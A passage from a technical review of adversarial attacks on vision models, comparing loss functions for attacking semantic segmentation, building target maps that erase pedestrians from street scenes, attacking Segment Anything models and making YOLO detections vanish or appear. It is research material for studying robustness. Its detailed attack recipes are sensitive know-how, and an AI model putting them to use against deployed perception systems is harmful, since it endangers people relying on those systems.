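This loss is 0 when the pixel is certainly right and can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69. Dividing its derivative by that of cross-entropy gives the weight:

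$$w = \tfrac12\,p\,\log\frac{1+p}{p}$$

The Jensen-Shannon weight $w$ is 0.35 at $p=1$ and shrinks to zero as $p$ does. The gradient magnitude, $w(1-p)$, is largest at about $p=0.32$, where a pixel in a two-class problem is already misclassified, though not by much. Jensen-Shannon therefore stops the attack from endlessly worsening badly misclassified pixels and still keeps recently flipped ones from reverting to the correct class, but its gradient is relatively small for pixels classified correctly with high confidence.

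### Tsallis cross-entropy and its peak

Matyasko and colleagues make the location of the strongest push adjustable. TsallisPGD, from May 2026, uses a family of losses with one parameter $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At $q=0$ it is $1-p$, the total probability the network gives the wrong classes. At $q=-2$ it is $(1-p^3)/3$. For any $q$ below 1 the loss can't exceed $1/(1-q)$, so a single pixel can't dominate the average.

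Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_q}{dp} = -p^{-q} = p^{1-q}\cdot\Big(-\frac1p\Big)$$

The factor $-1/p$ is the derivative of cross-entropy. Both losses depend on the logits only through $p$, so the remaining steps of backpropagation are identical and the weight is $w=p^{1-q}$. The push on the correct class's logit is then $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. Its logarithm is $(1-q)\log p+\log(1-p)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

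$$\frac{1-q}{p} = \frac{1}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The peak is at 0.5 for $q=0$, at 0.75 for $q=-2$ and at 0.8 for $q=-3$. Matyasko and colleagues derive the same expression from a lower bound on the length of the whole logit gradient. The expression is exact for the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit.

Here is the push for four two-class pixels. The pixels at 0.95 and 0.60 are right, and those at 0.40 and 0.01 are wrong.

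| Loss | Weight | $p=0.95$ | $p=0.60$ | $p=0.40$ | $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.990 |
| Masked | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.75 if right, 0.25 if wrong | 0.038 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.248 |
| CosPGD | $p/\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert_2$ | 0.050 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.010 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12 p\log\frac{1+p}{p}$ | 0.017 | 0.118 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
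| Tsallis, $q=0$ | $p$ | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| Tsallis, $q=-2$ | $p^3$ | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.000001 |

Under plain cross-entropy, the gradient from the pixel at 0.01 is about 20 times as large as the gradient from the one at 0.95. With $q=0$, the pixel at 0.95 has the larger gradient, by a factor of nearly five, and with $q=-2$ the factor is about 43,000. In the earlier example, where one wrong pixel opposes several correct ones, cross-entropy needs 20 correct pixels at 0.95 to decide the direction of the step. SegPGD needs seven at its halfway point, Jensen-Shannon needs two, and the masked, cosine and Tsallis losses need one.

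None of these losses raises the push on the pixel at 0.95 above 0.05. It gains only because they weaken the push on other pixels. The losses differ in which correct pixels benefit. The masked loss pushes a pixel at 0.60 eight times as hard as one at 0.95, so it acts mostly on pixels that are already close to being misclassified. With $q=-2$, the ratio is only two to one.

A very low $q$ also has a drawback. With $q=-2$, the loss does almost nothing to keep confidently misclassified pixels wrong, much like a mask. Unlike with a mask, though, a pixel's influence fades gradually, and one with a correct-class probability of 0.40 still contributes nearly as much to the gradient as one at 0.95. The attacker also has to choose $q$, and a bad choice can weaken the attack considerably.

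### Why these losses gain nothing on a classifier

A classifier gives one label, so the sum over pixels has a single term. The weight then scales the whole gradient, and PGD's sign function removes that scaling. Every loss in the table therefore gives exactly the same step as plain cross-entropy, except for the masked loss and the first iteration of SegPGD. If the weight is so small that it rounds to zero, there is no step.

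An untargeted attack on a classifier reaches this region of very low probability only after it has succeeded. A targeted attack lowers the loss on its chosen class, so it may well start there. If the chosen class has a probability of $10^{-16}$, the Tsallis weight for $q=-2$ is $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Attacks that use the size of the gradient, not just its sign, would slow down long before the weight became that small.

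Croce and colleagues call the vanishing gradient "completely undesired" for image classification, because a very confident wrong prediction would then be hard to change. This is also a problem when training a model, since it would learn least from its worst mistakes. In a segmentation attack, the attacker no longer needs to change a pixel whose gradient has vanished, and thousands of other pixels still determine the next step.

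### Comparing the losses, and the optimisers behind them

Croce and colleagues compared their three losses with SegPGD and CosPGD on six networks at three budgets each, using 300 iterations per attack. By their count, the masked loss gave the lowest accuracy of any single attack in 11 of the 18 cases, and the Jensen-Shannon loss did in the other 7. The balanced masked loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15 of the 18. Accuracy under the Jensen-Shannon loss was always lower than under CosPGD and never higher than under SegPGD.

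The masked loss did best at large budgets and Jensen-Shannon at small ones. Croce and colleagues conjecture that a large budget lets the attack push flipped pixels far past the decision boundary, so the loss can safely ignore them. With a small budget, they suggest, many flipped pixels stay close to the boundary, and the attack still has to keep them misclassified. This conjecture fits the oscillation example.

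However, the comparison changed the optimiser along with the loss. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD and a budget that shrinks during the attack. They had to re-implement SegPGD and CosPGD because they had no code for them, and they ran both with ordinary PGD and a fixed step size. Matyasko and colleagues later ran every loss with APGD and the shrinking budget. Both papers include the adversarially trained UPerNet on PASCAL VOC, and at a budget of 12 grey levels the attacks left these accuracies:

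| Loss | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |

Results for the two losses that had already used APGD barely changed. SegPGD improved by 9 points and CosPGD by 22, and both overtook Jensen-Shannon. SegPGD's loss was the same in both papers, so it had looked weaker than Jensen-Shannon because of its optimiser.

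CosPGD was also at a disadvantage because Croce and colleagues computed its weight using a sigmoid, which converts each logit separately to a number between 0 and 1. The original uses softmax, where a higher probability for one class means less for the others. For a badly misclassified pixel with a logit of 2 for its correct class and 6 for a wrong one, the softmax weight is 0.018, but the sigmoid weight is 0.66 because both sigmoid scores are close to 1. The sigmoid version therefore reduces this pixel's influence by only about a third, when the cosine weight should nearly eliminate it.

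Agnihotri and colleagues tested this directly by running both versions and SegPGD with APGD on the same UPerNet. At a budget of 12, the accuracy fell as follows:

| Iterations | CosPGD, softmax | CosPGD, sigmoid | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.3% | 65.5% | 58.1% |
| 30 | 42.1% | 54.5% | 48.3% |
| 100 | 36.0% | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| 300 | 34.6% | 47.4% | 35.9% |

Changing from sigmoid to softmax lowers final accuracy by about 13 points, more than half of the 22-point difference between the papers. The optimiser probably accounts for most of the rest, but the optimiser alone can't explain CosPGD's poor result, because even with APGD the sigmoid version is much weaker than Jensen-Shannon, which reaches 38.4%.

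In the table, CosPGD leads SegPGD by 6 points after 30 iterations, but after 300 SegPGD is slightly ahead, with an mIoU of 11.3 against 12.7. At a budget of 4, the two perform almost equally however many iterations they run. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute CosPGD's faster progress to smoother gradients. On DeepLabV3, another segmentation network, they found that the change in gradient from one iteration to the next stayed stable for CosPGD but grew over the run for SegPGD.

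Researchers often can't run attacks for many iterations, so results after only a few matter. On PASCAL VOC, SegPGD made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations, but less robust after five. Under CosPGD, DeepLabV3 already looked more robust after three. The older attacks were also weaker on these undefended networks. After 100 iterations, DeepLabV3's mIoU was 6.79 under PGD, 2.69 under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD.

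The results for masking contradict part of the argument for SegPGD. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring misclassified pixels throughout the attack was worse than phasing them back in, but Matyasko and colleagues, using APGD, found the opposite in most cases. Step size is probably the reason. Gu and colleagues used fixed steps of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, about a third of the perturbation budget, and steps that large can easily return misclassified pixels to their correct class. APGD can shorten its steps when progress stalls.

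### Six losses in 21 settings

The broadest like-for-like comparison is the one by Matyasko and colleagues. It covers seven networks, both ordinary and adversarially trained, at three budgets each. Every attack had the same optimiser and number of iterations, so differences should come mainly from the loss. They ranked the six losses from 1 (strongest) to 6 in each setting and averaged the ranks:

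| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, changing $q$ | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

Plain cross-entropy ranks last in almost every setting, which is the clearest result. The order of the other losses is less certain, because ranks don't show how large the differences are. Tsallis gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 of the 21 settings, but it never beat the best alternative by more than 0.8 points. In its worst setting, it was 1.4 points behind the masked loss. Its advantage is consistency, since the best alternative changes from one setting to the next.

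The masked loss is much less consistent. On the adversarially trained UPerNet for PASCAL VOC, at a budget of 4, it left 89.2% of pixels correctly classified, slightly more than the 89.0% left by plain cross-entropy. At a budget of 12, it reduced accuracy by 22 points more than plain cross-entropy did. This agrees with the suggestion that masking suits large budgets.

For mIoU, the comparison omits an important competitor, the balanced masked loss. The two papers share nine settings on adversarially trained UPerNet and Segmenter networks. In seven of them, the balanced loss, tested by Croce and colleagues, left a lower mIoU than Tsallis, tested by Matyasko and colleagues. On ADE20K with Segmenter, a transformer-based network, and a budget of 8, the scores were 5.6 and 7.6. These are separate runs, but both papers used the same kind of optimiser and got similar results for the masked loss.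 Tsallis alone is therefore not enough to test how far mIoU can fall. Its weights don't depend on class size, and neither paper seems to have tried combining it with class balancing.

### No single $q$ works everywhere

Matyasko and colleagues also ran the Tsallis loss with $q$ fixed at six values from −3 to 1, using one robust network for each of three datasets. These values of $q$ gave the lowest accuracy:

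| Dataset | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (0.25, 0.5 and 1 grey level) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| PASCAL VOC (4, 8 and 12) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| ADE20K (4, 8 and 12) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

On PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, a lower $q$, which gives less weight to wrong pixels, works better at larger budgets. Cityscapes doesn't follow this pattern, so $q$ can't be chosen from the budget alone. The best $q$ can also depend on the metric. On Cityscapes at the smallest budget, $q = -2$ lowered accuracy the most, but $q = 0$ lowered mIoU the most.

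A poor choice of $q$ can weaken the attack slightly or severely. On PASCAL VOC at a budget of 12, every value from −3 to −1 left between 31.5% and 32.3% of pixels correctly classified, while $q=0.5$ left 38.5% and plain cross-entropy left 52.4%. Taking the most damaging result for each image across several values lowered accuracy further, to 27.2%, so the most effective value varies between images.

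The final version of TsallisPGD therefore raises $q$ from −2 to 1 during the attack. It first pushes hardest on pixels with $p=0.75$, then on pixels with steadily lower probabilities. Like SegPGD, it ends with plain cross-entropy, by which time many pixels are misclassified and need to be kept that way. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates on validation images and used it unchanged on the test images. Both sets of images came from the same three datasets, so the result doesn't show that the schedule would suit very different scenes. As a next step, Matyasko and colleagues suggest choosing $q$ automatically at each iteration.

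### Starting with the least certain pixels

EroSeg, from January 2026, adds a second cut-off to the mask. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, begin with pixels that are right but have a confidence below 0.8, and then admit more confident ones. The threshold at iteration $t$ is

$$\tau_t = 1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

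With the paper's settings of $\tau_0=0.8$ and $\beta=0.8$, the threshold is 0.91 at the first iteration, 0.96 at the second and above 0.996 by the fifth. After that, the loss is close to ordinary masked cross-entropy, except that foreground pixels have a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. The idea is that a segmentation network uses neighbouring pixels to correct doubtful ones, so flipping the doubtful pixels first should weaken the support for the rest.

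Song and colleagues base the cut-off partly on a test in which attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect. They take this to mean that such pixels are stable. But cross-entropy has no gradient at a correct pixel whose probability is exactly 1, so the attack may have had little effect because of the loss, not because the pixels are stable. A loss built on logit differences, such as DAG's, would still have a gradient at those pixels.

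EroSeg starts with uncertain pixels and works up to confident ones, while TsallisPGD starts with fairly confident pixels and shifts weight toward less confident ones. Both papers report beating SegPGD and CosPGD, but neither compares EroSeg with TsallisPGD. Song and colleagues also didn't compare EroSeg with the Jensen-Shannon loss or the ordinary masked loss. A comparison with the masked loss would have shown whether the rising threshold adds anything to the mask.

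EroSeg's headline result is an mIoU below 3% on PASCAL VOC after ten iterations at a budget of 8. This isn't obviously better than CosPGD, which Agnihotri and colleagues report left an undefended PSPNet with an mIoU of 0.13% at the same budget and number of iterations. The networks weren't identical, and the step sizes apparently differed too (0.001 for EroSeg and 0.01 for CosPGD), so we can't tell from these figures which loss is stronger. But they suggest that CosPGD may have had a poor step size in the EroSeg comparison.

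### Does a stronger attack loss also train a stronger model?

Adversarial training requires generating attacked images quickly, so a loss that does more damage in a few steps should help. Gu and colleagues found that it did. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet trained on three-step SegPGD images kept an mIoU of 13.04 under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 3.95 after training on ordinary PGD images. But when they tested with 100 steps of SegPGD on PASCAL VOC, the scores were nearly the same, at 10.34 with SegPGD training and 9.67 with PGD training.

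Later results are less favourable to SegPGD. Song and colleagues trained DeepLabV3 and PSPNet on two datasets with three or seven attack steps. In seven of the eight settings, networks trained with SegPGD scored lower under 20 steps of PGD than those trained with plain PGD. Training with EroSeg gave the highest scores in all eight, but their table includes no long attack that uses a segmentation-specific loss, and the earlier results for three-step training showed that short attacks can be misleading.

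Croce and colleagues tried their own losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over plain cross-entropy. The evidence so far is much better for using these losses to test a network than to train one.

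## Forcing a chosen segmentation map

The losses in the previous section only have to make the network misclassify pixels. A targeted attack has to make it assign each pixel a particular class, so the attacker needs a complete target map $y^*$ before computing any loss.

### Building the target map

The simplest target gives every pixel the same class. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) uses single-colour maps like this on street scenes. Its other targets include a drawing of Hello Kitty, the text "ECCV 2018", a pattern of 19 strips and a real scene without cars. Another target shifts every class number in the ground truth by a constant, much like DAG's permutation of the class list, so no pixel keeps its true class.

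A segmentation map of a real scene is a less conspicuous target. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) calls a target static if the attacker uses one map for every image. For a fixed camera, that map could be the network's prediction from an earlier moment. A static target makes little sense for a moving camera, because the predicted scene would stay still while the view changed.

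Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, proposed a target that follows the image, which Maag and colleagues call the dynamic nearest neighbour method. It removes one class from the clean prediction and fills each gap with the nearest remaining class. Let $\hat y_i$ be the clean prediction at pixel $i$, $o$ the class to remove, and $I_o$ the set of pixels predicted as $o$. Then

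$$y^*_i = \begin{cases}\hat y_i & i \notin I_o\\ \hat y_{n(i)} & i \in I_o\end{cases}\qquad n(i) = \arg\min_{j\notin I_o}\ \text{distance}(i,j)$$

Suppose a row of pixels is labeled road, road, person, person, person, person, car, car. Removing "person" makes the first four pixels road and the last four car. Maag and colleagues also test a cruder version that turns every pedestrian pixel into road. *The Attack Generator* (2019) instead uses a "confusion" target that enlarges the pedestrian regions.

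### Pixels to change and pixels to preserve

The basic loss for any of these maps is the average cross-entropy on the target, which the attacker minimises. For a single class $c$ everywhere, each pixel contributes $-\log p_{i,c}$. For a fixed scene it contributes $-\log p_{i,y^*_i}$. The same loss works for removing a class, but most of its terms then concern pixels that should stay as they are. Metzen and colleagues therefore weight the two groups separately:

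$$\mathcal{L}_\omega = -\frac{1}{HW}\Big[\omega\sum_{i\in I_o}\log p_{i,y^*_i} + (1-\omega)\sum_{i\notin I_o}\log p_{i,y^*_i}\Big]$$

If pedestrians cover 1% of the image, there are 99 background terms for every pedestrian term. Setting $\omega=0.99$ gives the two groups equal total weight, and $\omega=0.9999$ gives the pedestrians about 100 times as much as the background. Metzen and colleagues measured the trade-off on Cityscapes at a budget of 10 grey levels, using one perturbation for all images:

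| $\omega$ | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted loss | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Some networks depend on this weighting far more than others. *SwitchPatch* (2025), a study of physical patches, uses a weight mask to focus its segmentation loss on the victim object. In one test scenario, removing the mask lowered the success rate from 90.3% to 87.8% on DeepLabV3, but from 83.1% to 10.7% on SegFormer, a transformer.

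Weighting doesn't stop pixels that already match the target from interfering with the rest. Suppose the target class has probability 0.99 at every background pixel and 0.01 at every pedestrian pixel. The gradient on the target logit then has magnitude 0.01 at each background pixel and 0.99 at each pedestrian pixel. If pedestrians cover 1% of the image and the loss is unweighted, these magnitudes add up to the same total for both groups. If the two groups' gradients push an input value in opposite directions, the attack could slightly raise the target probability at background pixels instead of changing the predictions at pedestrian pixels.

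Metzen and colleagues avoid this by setting a pixel's loss to zero once the network predicts its target class with confidence above $\tau=0.75$. Unlike the masked losses in the previous section, this rule keeps each pixel in the loss until it is classified as its target class with some margin, and the pixel returns to the loss if that confidence falls below 0.75.

### One perturbation for every image

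Fischer and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image. At a budget of about 10 grey levels, they hid over 85% of person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background. Metzen and colleagues then looked for universal perturbations, which an attacker can add to any image without computing a new gradient. They averaged the gradient over $m$ training images, each with its own target map, and followed its sign for 60 iterations:

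$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}_\omega\big(f(x_k+\delta^t),\,y^*_k\big)\Big)\Big)$$

For the static target they used the unweighted loss and 2,975 training images. For pedestrian removal they used 1,700 images and $\omega=0.9999$, and repeated a 512 by 512 tile across the image to reduce overfitting. They tested both on FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, with images that had played no part in the optimisation:

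| Budget (grey levels) | Static target: pixels matching it | Removal: pedestrian pixels hidden | Removal: background preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The static result is the more impressive of the two because a single noise pattern made the network output nearly the same street for hundreds of different photographs. But the target was a Cityscapes scene, and most Cityscapes images have road and buildings in roughly the same places. Some of the 60.9% agreement at the smallest budget probably existed before the attack.

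The removal result is weaker than it looks. If pedestrians cover 1% of a 512 by 1,024 pixel image, hiding 92% of the pedestrian pixels changes the predicted class of about 4,800 pixels, while failing to preserve 14% of the background changes about 73,000. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted maps look patchy and would probably raise suspicion on closer inspection. A pedestrian pixel also counts as hidden if the network assigns it any other class, so the 92% doesn't measure how often the attack produced the class chosen by the nearest-neighbour method.

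With a budget of 10, the removal attack hid 100% of pedestrian pixels in the training images, so its remaining failures to hide pedestrians in new images are mostly due to overfitting. The background was no better preserved in the training images (87%) than in new ones, which suggests that the optimisation itself fell short at preserving it. The static perturbation did not reproduce its target map on another network, PSPNet. It cut the IoU with the ground truth from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU with the target map was only 9.5%.

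### Houdini and the task's own score

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, tried to bring the task's own score, which for segmentation is usually mIoU, into the objective. Let $g(x,y)$ be the score the network gives a complete output $y$, $\hat y$ the output with the highest score, and $\ell(\hat y,y)$ the task loss, such as one minus the IoU. The Houdini loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_H = P_{\gamma\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot\ell(\hat y,y)$$

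A targeted attacker sets $y$ to the target map and minimises this loss. Since $\hat y$ has the highest score, the probability is at least one half, so Houdini lies between half the task loss and the full task loss. Cross-entropy is not bounded in terms of the IoU in this way.

However, the IoU still has no useful gradient, and Houdini doesn't supply one. Writing $d = g(x,\hat y)-g(x,y)$, the derivatives with respect to the two scores are

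$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_H}{\partial g(x,\hat y)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2}\,\ell(\hat y,y) = -\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_H}{\partial g(x,y)}$$

A step therefore lowers the current prediction's score and raises the target's, like DAG's logit difference, and the task loss only scales the step. If the attacker computes one task loss for the whole map, that loss multiplies the entire gradient, so taking the gradient's sign removes it. If the exponential factor were applied to each pixel separately, it would favour pixels near the decision boundary, since it is 1 at $d=0$ but only 0.011 at $d=3$. Cisse and colleagues expect $d$ to be small, which is reasonable when the target is the runner-up class but much less so for an arbitrary target map.

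The measured benefit for segmentation is modest. Cisse and colleagues attacked Dilation10, another early network, on Cityscapes and recorded the root mean square size of the perturbation:

| | Training loss | Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 50% drop in the score | 0.0037 | 0.0026 |
| Untargeted, end of the run | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted, 50% drop in the score | 0.0074 | 0.0054 |
| Targeted, end of the run | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

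Houdini needed a smaller perturbation than the training loss to get halfway to the target, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of the attack. The comparison doesn't give the final mIoU, so it's unclear which loss came closer to the target. The evidence for Houdini is stronger in human pose estimation, where it made every predicted joint position wrong after about 100 iterations, while the training loss had not done so after 300.

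### Why part of the original map usually survives

A single perturbation has to make the network assign every pixel its target class. Metzen and colleagues point out that the predictions for different pixels depend on largely overlapping parts of the image, so an attacker can't choose the noise for each prediction independently.

Context may also restore what the attack has changed. *SegTrans* (2025) gives this as a reason why attacks lose effectiveness, and Song and colleagues built EroSeg on the same idea. This is more of an explanation than a measured cause, but an experiment by Fischer and colleagues fits it. They took finished perturbations and kept only the noise on the person pixels. At small budgets this hid fewer people than the full perturbation, but at larger budgets it still hid most of them. The noise on the surroundings had evidently been helping, although they didn't re-optimise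 the noise for the person pixels alone, which might have recovered some of the lost effect.

Measuring an attack by the pixels that differ from the ground truth, rather than those that match the target, can make a successful attack look partial. If the target and the true map agree on half the pixels, a perfect attack scores 50%. Maag and colleagues used this measure and found scores of only around 50% for attacks aimed at a fixed street scene, and they suggest such overlap as a possible reason. The pixel success ratio avoids this problem.

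### Are plausible scenes easier to reach?

A plausible scene has some advantages as a target. It often agrees with much of the clean prediction, and each pixel's target label fits those of its neighbours. If the target is the map of a real image, the network also produces something close to it from that image's internal features. A Hello Kitty map may have no such features. The feature-matching attack by Halmosi and Jelasity tries to match the real image's features, and their hybrid version gives equal weight to feature matching and cross-entropy on the target map.

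A plausible target map needs precise boundaries. To remove one pedestrian, for example, the attack must preserve every kerb and car around them, whereas a map that labels the whole image as road has no boundaries to reproduce. Attacks can also produce arbitrary shapes. Cisse and colleagues made a network output the outline of a cartoon minion with a barely noticeable perturbation.

It is unclear which effect is stronger, because none of these experiments compares a plausible and an implausible target that change the same number of pixels. There is some indirect evidence that similar targets are easier. Cisse and colleagues could make a speech recognition model output phrases that sounded like the original, but more distant target phrases tended to produce wrong transcriptions that didn't match the target. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) pairs semantically close classes to make its attacks more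 efficient, but it plants backdoors during training instead of perturbing test images.

### Masks without classes

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask of the object there. It gives each pixel a score, and pixels with positive scores belong to the mask. SAM doesn't assign classes, so an attacker has to change the scores instead.

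Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, removed masks by pushing every score $s_i$ towards −10, a typical value for background pixels. Their ClipMSE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} = \sum_i\big(\max(s_i,-10)+10\big)^2$$

The derivative at a pixel is $2(s_i+10)$ when its score is above −10 and zero when it is below. It is 40 at a score of 10, 22 at a score of 1, and still 18 at −1, where the pixel has already been removed. Without the clipping, a pixel at −14 would have a derivative of −8, which would push its score back up towards −10. With ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8, the average IoU between the clean and attacked masks fell to 0.164 for the plain squared loss and 0.049 for the clipped one. With a single step the two were almost equal (0.487 and 0.481), as one would expect if few scores had passed −10.

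Measuring attack success requires a threshold here too. *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model (SAM)* (2024) reports the shares of masks whose IoU with the ground truth is at most 50% and at most 10%. Neither figure distinguishes a vanished mask from one in the wrong place.

To force a chosen mask, the attacker has to raise the scores inside the target region and lower them outside it. Zhang and colleagues show circles, squares and a cow-shaped mask on a picture of a dog. Copying a mask to a new position was easier than moving it, because moving it also requires erasing the original. When they aimed for the mask of another object in the same image, part of the dog's mask remained. They give no success rate for these selected examples. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (2024) targets the inverted mask, the only output that gets every pixel wrong.

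*Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* (2024) found that attacks made for one prompt transferred poorly to unseen prompts. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by optimising over many random point prompts at once. The average IoU at a new point was 0.42 after optimising for one prompt, 0.12 for 100 and 0.10 for 400.

More recent attacks on SAM's successors try to make masks vanish under many prompts rather than produce a chosen mask. SAM2 handles video and remembers earlier frames. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, report that an earlier attack, DarkSAM, cut SAM's average mIoU by 98% but SAM2's by only 22%. They attribute the difference to SAM2's stored prompt and memory. Their universal perturbation combines a loss on the mask scores with terms that disrupt the image features and the similarity between consecutive frames. On video, it reduced average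 mIoU to between 34% and 49%, depending on the model and prompt type.

SAM3 also accepts short text prompts and has a detector that decides whether the named object is present. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, attack that decision directly. For each prompt type $j$ (text, point or box), the main part of their objective pulls a frame-level presence score $r_j$ and a set of local scores $z_j$ towards a negative value $\tau$:

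$$\sum_{j}\Big[(r_j-\tau)^2 + \lambda_j\,\|z_j-\tau\|_2^2\Big]$$

Zhou and colleagues give boxes extra weight because they found boxes hardest to attack. The loss as printed has no clipping, so it also pulls scores below $\tau$ back up, a flaw that ClipMSE removed. With text prompts, the attack still cut the average mIoU on video from 70.2% to 4.6% across SAM3 and two variants. With box prompts on a YouTube dataset, it cut the average only from 77.9% to 37.3%. A box already gives the model the object's location, so the presence scores may matter less. But Zhou and colleagues optimised the perturbation on the dataset they used for the text test, so the difference between datasets could also explain part of the gap.

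## Using the detector's training loss term by term

A target for a detector is a list of boxes instead of a map of pixels. Once the attacker has chosen the list, the detector's own training loss measures how far the current output is from it. Chow and colleagues built their TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient) attacks on this idea in April 2020. The attacks all use the same update and differ only in the reference list and in whether each step lowers or raises the loss.

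### The YOLO-style loss in full

Chow and colleagues write the loss out for YOLOv3. For candidate $i$, let $o_i$ be the objectness, $p_{i,c}$ the probability of class $c$, $(u_i,v_i)$ the centre of the box, and $w_i$ and $h_i$ its width and height. The stars and the pairing indicator $m_i$ mean the same as in the generic detector loss. The terms are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_i m_i\log o_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} = -\sum_i (1-m_i)\log(1-o_i)$$

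$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \sum_i m_i\Big[(u_i^*-u_i)^2+(v_i^*-v_i)^2+\big(\sqrt{w_i^*}-\sqrt{w_i}\big)^2+\big(\sqrt{h_i^*}-\sqrt{h_i}\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_i m_i\sum_c\Big[p^*_{i,c}\log p_{i,c}+(1-p^*_{i,c})\log(1-p_{i,c})\Big]$$

The full loss is their weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}+\lambda_{\text{noobj}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}}+\lambda_{\text{loc}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}$$

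The square roots make errors on small boxes count for more. Widening a 20-pixel box by 10 pixels adds about 1.0 to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$, but widening a 200-pixel box by the same amount adds only 0.12. An attack on this term therefore raises the loss most by distorting small boxes.

### One loss, three attacks

| Attack | Reference list | Each step |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | empty | lowers the loss |
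| Mislabelling | the clean detections, with wrong classes | lowers the loss |
| Fabrication (April 2020) | the clean detections | raises the loss |

When the list is empty, every $m_i$ is zero and three of the four terms disappear. A vanishing attack then only lowers the objectness of every candidate.

Mislabelling keeps all four terms. The clean boxes are also the reference boxes, so the box term normally starts at zero and only resists later movement. The objectness terms also preserve the existing detections, so the change comes from the class term. If the correct class has probability 0.95 and the chosen wrong class 0.001, the loss pushes the correct class's logit down with strength 0.95 and the wrong class's logit up with strength 0.999. Chow and colleagues test two choices of wrong class, the second most likely and the least likely according to the detector.

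Fabrication raises the loss on what the detector already reports, without specifying which false objects to add. This is the same as the untargeted problem described earlier. It isn't obvious why raising this loss should create boxes instead of removing them.

### Why raising the full loss creates boxes

Suppose an image has one real object, whose candidate has objectness 0.9, and 10,000 empty candidates with objectness 0.001 each. Set $\lambda_{\text{noobj}}$ to 1. The derivative of $-\log o$ with respect to the objectness logit is $o-1$, and that of $-\log(1-o)$ is $o$. The attacks then push the objectness logits like this (the last row is a later version of fabrication):

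| | Real object | Each empty candidate | All empty candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | −0.9 | −0.001 | −10 |
| Mislabelling | +0.1 | −0.001 | −10 |
| Fabrication, April 2020 | −0.1 | +0.001 | +10 |
| Fabrication, July 2020 | +0.9 | +0.001 | +10 |

The April version of fabrication also pushes the real object's score down, but only with a strength of 0.1, while the total push on the empty candidates is 100 times as large. The empty candidates can also add far more to the loss. Lowering the real object's score from 0.9 to 0.01 raises the loss by 4.5, while raising one empty candidate's score to 0.99 raises it by 4.6, and there are 10,000 empty candidates.

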